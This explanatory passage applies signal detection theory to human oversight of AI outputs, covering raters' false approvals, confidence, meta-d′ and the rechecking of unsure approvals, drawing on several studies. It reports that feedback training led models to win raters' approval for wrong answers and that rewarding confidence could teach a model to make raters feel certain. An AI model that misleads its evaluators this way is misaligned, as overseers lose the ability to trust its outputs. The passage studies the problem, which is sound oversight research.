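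### Comparing a weak model with a strong one

Suppose raters judge a weak model that is right 50% of the time and then, in a separate session, a strong one that is right 90% of the time. Raters who adjust their criterion to each session could approve 23% of the weak model's errors and 76% of the strong model's, even if the errors were equally easy to spot. We couldn't tell from this rise in F whether the stronger model was more misleading. Such a shift in criterion can't explain the main result of Wen and colleagues, because their models were right about equally often before and after training.

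The simplest precaution is to mix the two models' outputs and hide which model produced each one. This also holds the base rate fixed for both. Separate sessions can also work if each contains the same share of correct outputs. But a balanced test measures how raters behave when half of the outputs are wrong. If H is 77% and F is 23% in that test, the false-discovery rate would be about 3% for a model that is right 90% of the time. It would be about 8% if raters become more lenient in everyday use, as in the table.

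To predict everyday performance, researchers have to measure how raters respond to the base rate. They can draw sets of outputs from a single model, with 50%, 70% or 90% of them correct, and assign different raters to each set so that habits from one don't carry over to another. The regression that accounts for differences between raters and items can then include a term b₄ × ln[p/(1 − p)], where p is the proportion of correct outputs. A b₄ of zero means raters ignore the base rate, and a negative value means they become stricter as errors become rarer. For raters who maximise accuracy under equal costs, b₄ is 1/d′, or 0.67 for a d′ of 1.5.

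The p in that term must be the share of correct outputs among all those raters see, including any with known answers that the developer has planted. If half of the planted outputs are wrong, errors seem more common and raters become stricter, so the test changes what it is meant to measure. Epping and colleagues recommend using one set that matches the real mix to measure performance, and a separate set whose mix counteracts the bias through feedback. The first set must be large enough to contain a useful number of errors.

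## How confident are raters when they approve a wrong output?

The false-positive rate counts every wrong approval equally, whether the rater was certain or barely leaning towards yes. The rater's confidence matters when a developer can recheck only some approvals. Rechecking the approvals that raters were unsure about will find most of the errors if raters tend to feel unsure when they approve a wrong output, but will miss the errors if raters tend to feel certain.

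### Confidence in the main experiment

Wen and colleagues compared raters' confidence in wrong outputs before and after the model's feedback training. After training, text raters approved more wrong answers with 100% confidence. Programming raters also approved more wrong programs, but mainly with 75% confidence. Wen and colleagues suspect that these raters knew the problems were hard and so hesitated to call any program free of bugs. They describe the results as preliminary, and the paper's text gives no figures for these increases.

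The reported confidence ratings cover only wrong outputs. To know whether rechecking approvals made with 75% confidence would help, a developer also needs to know how many correct programs raters approved at that level. If raters were just as hesitant about correct programs, their hesitation would not help identify the wrong ones.

The payments also distorted the ratings. To discourage "unsure" answers, Wen and colleagues used a bonus scheme that they warn was not a proper scoring rule. A proper scoring rule pays people most, on average, when they state their true confidence. Programming raters earned $9 for a correct verdict at 100% confidence and $4 at 75%. They earned $1 for an incorrect verdict at 100% and $2 at 75%, and always earned $2 for "unsure". The table shows the average pay these amounts imply.

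| Chance that the verdict is right | Claim 100% | Claim 75% | Say "unsure" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | $5.00 | $3.00 | $2.00 |
| 75% | $7.00 | $3.50 | $2.00 |
| 90% | $8.20 | $3.80 | $2.00 |

Programming raters earned the most on average by claiming 100% confidence, even if they were guessing at random. Those who chose 75% were therefore probably in real doubt, unless they hadn't worked out that 100% paid more. Text raters earned the same for a correct verdict at either confidence level, so they lost nothing by claiming 100%.

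A proper scoring rule could pay $9 minus $8 times the squared difference between the rater's stated probability that an output is correct and the truth (1 for a correct output, 0 for an incorrect one). A rater who thought an output was 75% likely to be correct would expect $7.50 for saying 75%, and $7.00 for saying either 50% or 100%.

Raters' confidence also changed when Wen and colleagues trained the model with rewards for true correctness instead of apparent correctness. Text raters often chose "unsure" because this training had not improved the model's explanations. Since "unsure" counts as a rejection, the smaller rise in false positives in that test may partly reflect raters' indecision rather than their ability to notice errors. Programming raters became more confident and better calibrated.

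### Calibration and self-knowledge

Confidence ratings can show whether raters are more confident in correct outputs than in incorrect ones. This is ordinary sensitivity, with each confidence level as a point on the ROC curve. The ratings can also show whether raters are more confident in their own verdicts when those verdicts are right. Confidence in a verdict differs from confidence in the output, since a rater who gives an output a 0% chance of being correct is completely confident in rejecting it.

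Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If a rater is right on 75% of the verdicts given with 75% confidence, those confidence ratings are well calibrated. But calibration alone isn't enough to find errors. A rater who is right 75% of the time and claims 75% confidence in every verdict is perfectly calibrated, but the confidence ratings don't help separate right verdicts from wrong ones.

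Second-order sensitivity is how well a rater's confidence separates their right verdicts from their wrong ones. Fleming and Lau (2014) start from a table much like the one for hits and false positives in *How to measure metacognition*. The second-order hit rate is the share of right verdicts that a rater gives with high confidence, and the second-order false-positive rate is the share of wrong verdicts given with high confidence.

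Suppose raters D and E each judge 100 correct and 100 incorrect outputs. Both have a hit rate of 75% and a false-positive rate of 25%, and they are equally confident overall.

| | Rater D | Rater E |
|---|---|---|
| Right verdicts with high confidence | 90 of 150 | 78 of 150 |
| Wrong verdicts with high confidence | 14 of 50 | 26 of 50 |
| d′ | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| meta-d′ | 1.35 | 0 |

Rater D is highly confident in 60% of their correct verdicts but only 28% of their wrong ones. For rater E, both shares are 52%, so E's confidence does not help predict whether E is right.

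The usual d′ formula doesn't suit the two second-order rates because it assumes bell curves of equal width. The curves for right and wrong verdicts are pieces of the original curves, cut off at the approval threshold, so they don't have that shape. The area under a second-order ROC curve doesn't depend on this assumption, but it still tends to be higher for raters who find the task easier.

Maniscalco and Lau (2012), in *A signal detection theoretic approach for estimating metacognitive sensitivity from confidence ratings*, proposed meta-d′ to solve both problems. The calculation has four steps:

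1. Calculate the rater's d′ and criterion from the verdicts.
2. Imagine ideal raters with the same bias but different values of d′, whose confidence uses all the evidence behind their verdicts.
3. Find the ideal rater whose confidence would separate right from wrong verdicts as well as the real rater's does. That ideal rater's d′ is the real rater's meta-d′.
4. Compare meta-d′ with d′, by division or subtraction.

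Rater D's ratio is 1, which means that the confidence ratings reflect all the evidence behind the verdicts. Rater E's is 0. A rater between them, with high confidence in 84 right verdicts and 20 wrong ones, would have a meta-d′ of about 0.67 and a ratio of one half. This rater differs from D by only six verdicts in each row, so estimates from a few dozen judgments per person would be very noisy.

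The ratio is also unstable when d′ is small, so Fleming and Lau suggest subtracting or taking logarithms instead. They point out that people who perform at chance can't know which of their verdicts are right, because those verdicts are right only by luck. The text raters in the main experiment had a reconstructed d′ near or below zero after training, so their confidence probably contained almost no useful information about their mistakes.

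Meta-d′ normally covers both approvals and rejections, but a developer who rechecks approvals needs to know only about the approvals. A rater's confidence might distinguish correct from incorrect rejections but not correct from incorrect approvals. In a later chapter, *Signal Detection Theory Analysis of Type 1 and Type 2 Data*, Maniscalco and Lau describe a version of meta-d′ that covers one kind of response at a time.

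### How well people judge a model's answers

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda et al., 2024) compares people's confidence in models' answers with the models' own confidence. UC Irvine (2025) announced the study's online publication in *Nature Machine Intelligence* on January 24, 2025. The figures below come from the preprint.

In the first experiment, 122 people each read a model's answers to 40 questions, with explanations, and estimated the probability that each answer was correct. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. All three models are now dated. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers measured a model's own confidence as the probability it assigned to the option it chose. For trivia, they asked the model whether its answer was true and measured the probability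 it assigned to "true".

| Model | AUC, participants | AUC, model's own confidence |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.589 | 0.751 |
| PaLM 2 | 0.602 | 0.746 |
| GPT-4o | 0.592 | 0.781 |

Assuming bell curves of equal width, the participants' AUCs correspond to a d′ of 0.32 to 0.37, close to the reconstructed values for Wen and colleagues' text raters before training. The models' AUCs correspond to a d′ of 0.94 to 1.10. The two columns measure different abilities, though, because the models were judging their own answers (second-order AUC) and the participants were judging someone else's (first-order AUC).

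The participants also had little relevant knowledge of their own. On the multiple-choice questions, they answered after seeing the model's answer and agreed with it 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. People who considered themselves knowledgeable about a topic were not reliably better at judging the model's answers.

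#### Longer explanations and honest wording

In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations and how much certainty they expressed. Longer explanations made people more confident but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The average AUC was 0.54 for long explanations and 0.57 when people saw only the answer and a phrase such as "I am somewhat sure". The data were about four times as likely if length had no effect on AUC as if it had one. If people had been approving or rejecting the answers, the added confidence would appear as a shift toward leniency, with more approvals of both correct and incorrect answers.

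People also trusted answers less when the explanation began with "I am not sure". To see whether such wording could help, the researchers kept only the ratings where it happened to match the model's own confidence. In this subset, participants' AUC rose and their calibration improved. But this was a simulation using selected ratings, and the researchers didn't test a model that always used matching wording. Participants' own answers didn't become more accurate, because knowing the model was probably wrong didn't tell them the right answer.

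Steyvers and colleagues suggest that RLHF may be one reason default explanations are overconfident, since people tend to prefer long and detailed answers. Another possible reason is that once a model has committed to an answer, it generates text that supports it. They didn't test either possibility. If raters approve hesitant answers less often, though, training on their feedback would make models less likely to express doubt, even when the doubt is justified.

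### When people stop saying "I don't know"

A developer can recheck doubtful verdicts only if raters admit they are unsure. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) tested whether access to a model makes people less likely to admit this. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could decline to answer any of them. The researchers chose questions that their model, Step 3.5 Flash, almost always got wrong.

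The table shows the share of questions people declined when accuracy carried no reward.

| Study | How the advice appeared | Declined without AI | Declined with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a | On request, live | 36% | 6% |
| 1b | On request, prewritten | 44% | 3% |
| 2 | On request, prewritten | 17% | 1% |
| 3 | On request, prewritten | 32% | 2% |
| 4 | Automatically | 35% | 1% |

Study 2 also measured confidence on a scale from 0 to 100. Without AI, average confidence was 29.6 and people answered 28% of questions correctly, so their confidence roughly matched their accuracy. With AI, average confidence rose to 75.9 and accuracy fell to 10%. Shaw and Nave also found that people who consulted a faulty chatbot became less accurate but more confident.

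Paying people for accuracy helped a little. In some conditions, people gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, so an answer was worth giving only if it was more likely right than wrong. In Study 3, which repeated this rule before every question, people with AI declined 8% of questions instead of 2%, while people without AI declined 41%. Those offered the reward also asked for advice less often and answered more questions correctly.

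These participants were answering questions, not rating outputs, and they had no passage or test results to check. Because the advice was nearly always wrong, the experiments can't show whether people would have been more confident in good advice than in bad. Marcoccia and colleagues also leave open whether the rate of declining would fall as much if the AI were usually right. Still, the results suggest that people may rarely use an "unsure" option when a fluent answer is already on the screen.

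### What an adviser's self-knowledge is worth

A judge that is less confident when it is likely to be wrong can be more useful than a more accurate judge. *Beyond Accuracy: How AI Metacognitive Sensitivity improves AI-assisted Decision Making* (Li and Steyvers, 2025) modelled this for a person who receives an answer and a confidence rating from an AI adviser.

Write h for the person's accuracy, a for the adviser's accuracy, and d for the distance between the adviser's confidence in right and wrong answers, in standard deviations. An ideal person follows the adviser only when its confidence implies a chance of being right that is higher than h. Then

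final accuracy = h[aΦ(r) + (1 − a)Φ(r + d)] + a[1 − Φ(r)],

where r = [logit(h) − logit(a)]/d − d/2 and logit(x) = ln[x/(1 − x)]. Φ is the reverse of z and gives the share of a standard bell curve below a point. Φ(r) is the share of the adviser's right answers that the person ignores, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that the person ignores. A large d keeps the first share low and the second high.

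Li and Steyvers then had 110 people identify the most common colour among moving dots, with help from one of five advisers. The predictions in the table come from the formula, with h set to 55%, the participants' average accuracy before advice. The adviser with an AUC of 0.50 has a d of zero, so the best policy is to always follow it.

| Adviser's accuracy | AUC of its confidence | Predicted final accuracy | Observed final accuracy |
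|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 66% | 67% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 71% | 69% |
| 66% | 0.89 | 76% | 73% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 82% | 78% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 77% | 78% |

Participants got more help from the least accurate adviser than from three of the four advisers that were right 66% of the time. They saw the correct answer after every trial, so they could learn how much to trust the adviser's confidence. Raters and their reviewers rarely get this feedback.

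The same reasoning should apply when a rater's verdict goes to a second reviewer. A developer who chooses raters by accuracy alone might reject someone whose doubts are unusually informative. But in the model, the adviser's self-knowledge doesn't help a person who is only guessing, so a rater's self-knowledge wouldn't help a second reviewer who can't judge the outputs.

### When rechecking unsure approvals works

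The number of errors found by rechecking low-confidence approvals depends on how well raters can tell when they are likely to be wrong. Raters D and E each approve 75 correct and 25 incorrect outputs. If their confidence splits the same way for approvals and rejections, each has 48 low-confidence approvals. A perfect recheck of those would find 18 of D's 25 errors but only 12 of E's, the same number that rechecking 48 randomly chosen approvals would find on average.

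Rechecking low-confidence approvals takes more work per error found as the model improves. If 90% of outputs are correct and D rates outputs as before, 1,000 outputs produce 288 low-confidence approvals, 18 of them wrong. The developer has to recheck 16 approvals for each error found, up from fewer than three in the balanced test. The recheck would still lower the share of approved outputs that are wrong from 3.6% to 1.0%.

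Feedback training can also change the share of wrong approvals that a recheck finds. Suppose it raises D's wrong approvals in the balanced test from 25 to 40. If the 15 extra errors are all low-confidence approvals, as might happen with programs, the recheck finds 33 of the 40. If they are all high-confidence approvals, which is closer to what happened with the text questions, the recheck still finds 18 and misses 22 instead of 7. A developer who looked only at the recheck results would not see this increase in missed errors.

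For programs, rechecking the 75% approvals is worth trying, particularly if the second check runs more tests instead of asking another rater to read the code under the same time limit. For text questions like those in the main experiment, low confidence is a poor guide to which approvals to recheck, because raters could barely tell right answers from wrong ones and approved many of the wrong ones with certainty. For both, the developer should also recheck a random sample of the confident approvals. If none of 100 is wrong, the error rate among all confident approvals is probably below 3%.

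Using confidence as part of the reward is riskier. If only confident approvals counted, the model would be rewarded for making raters feel certain. Steyvers and colleagues' results suggest that longer explanations could make raters more certain without making the answers easier to judge.
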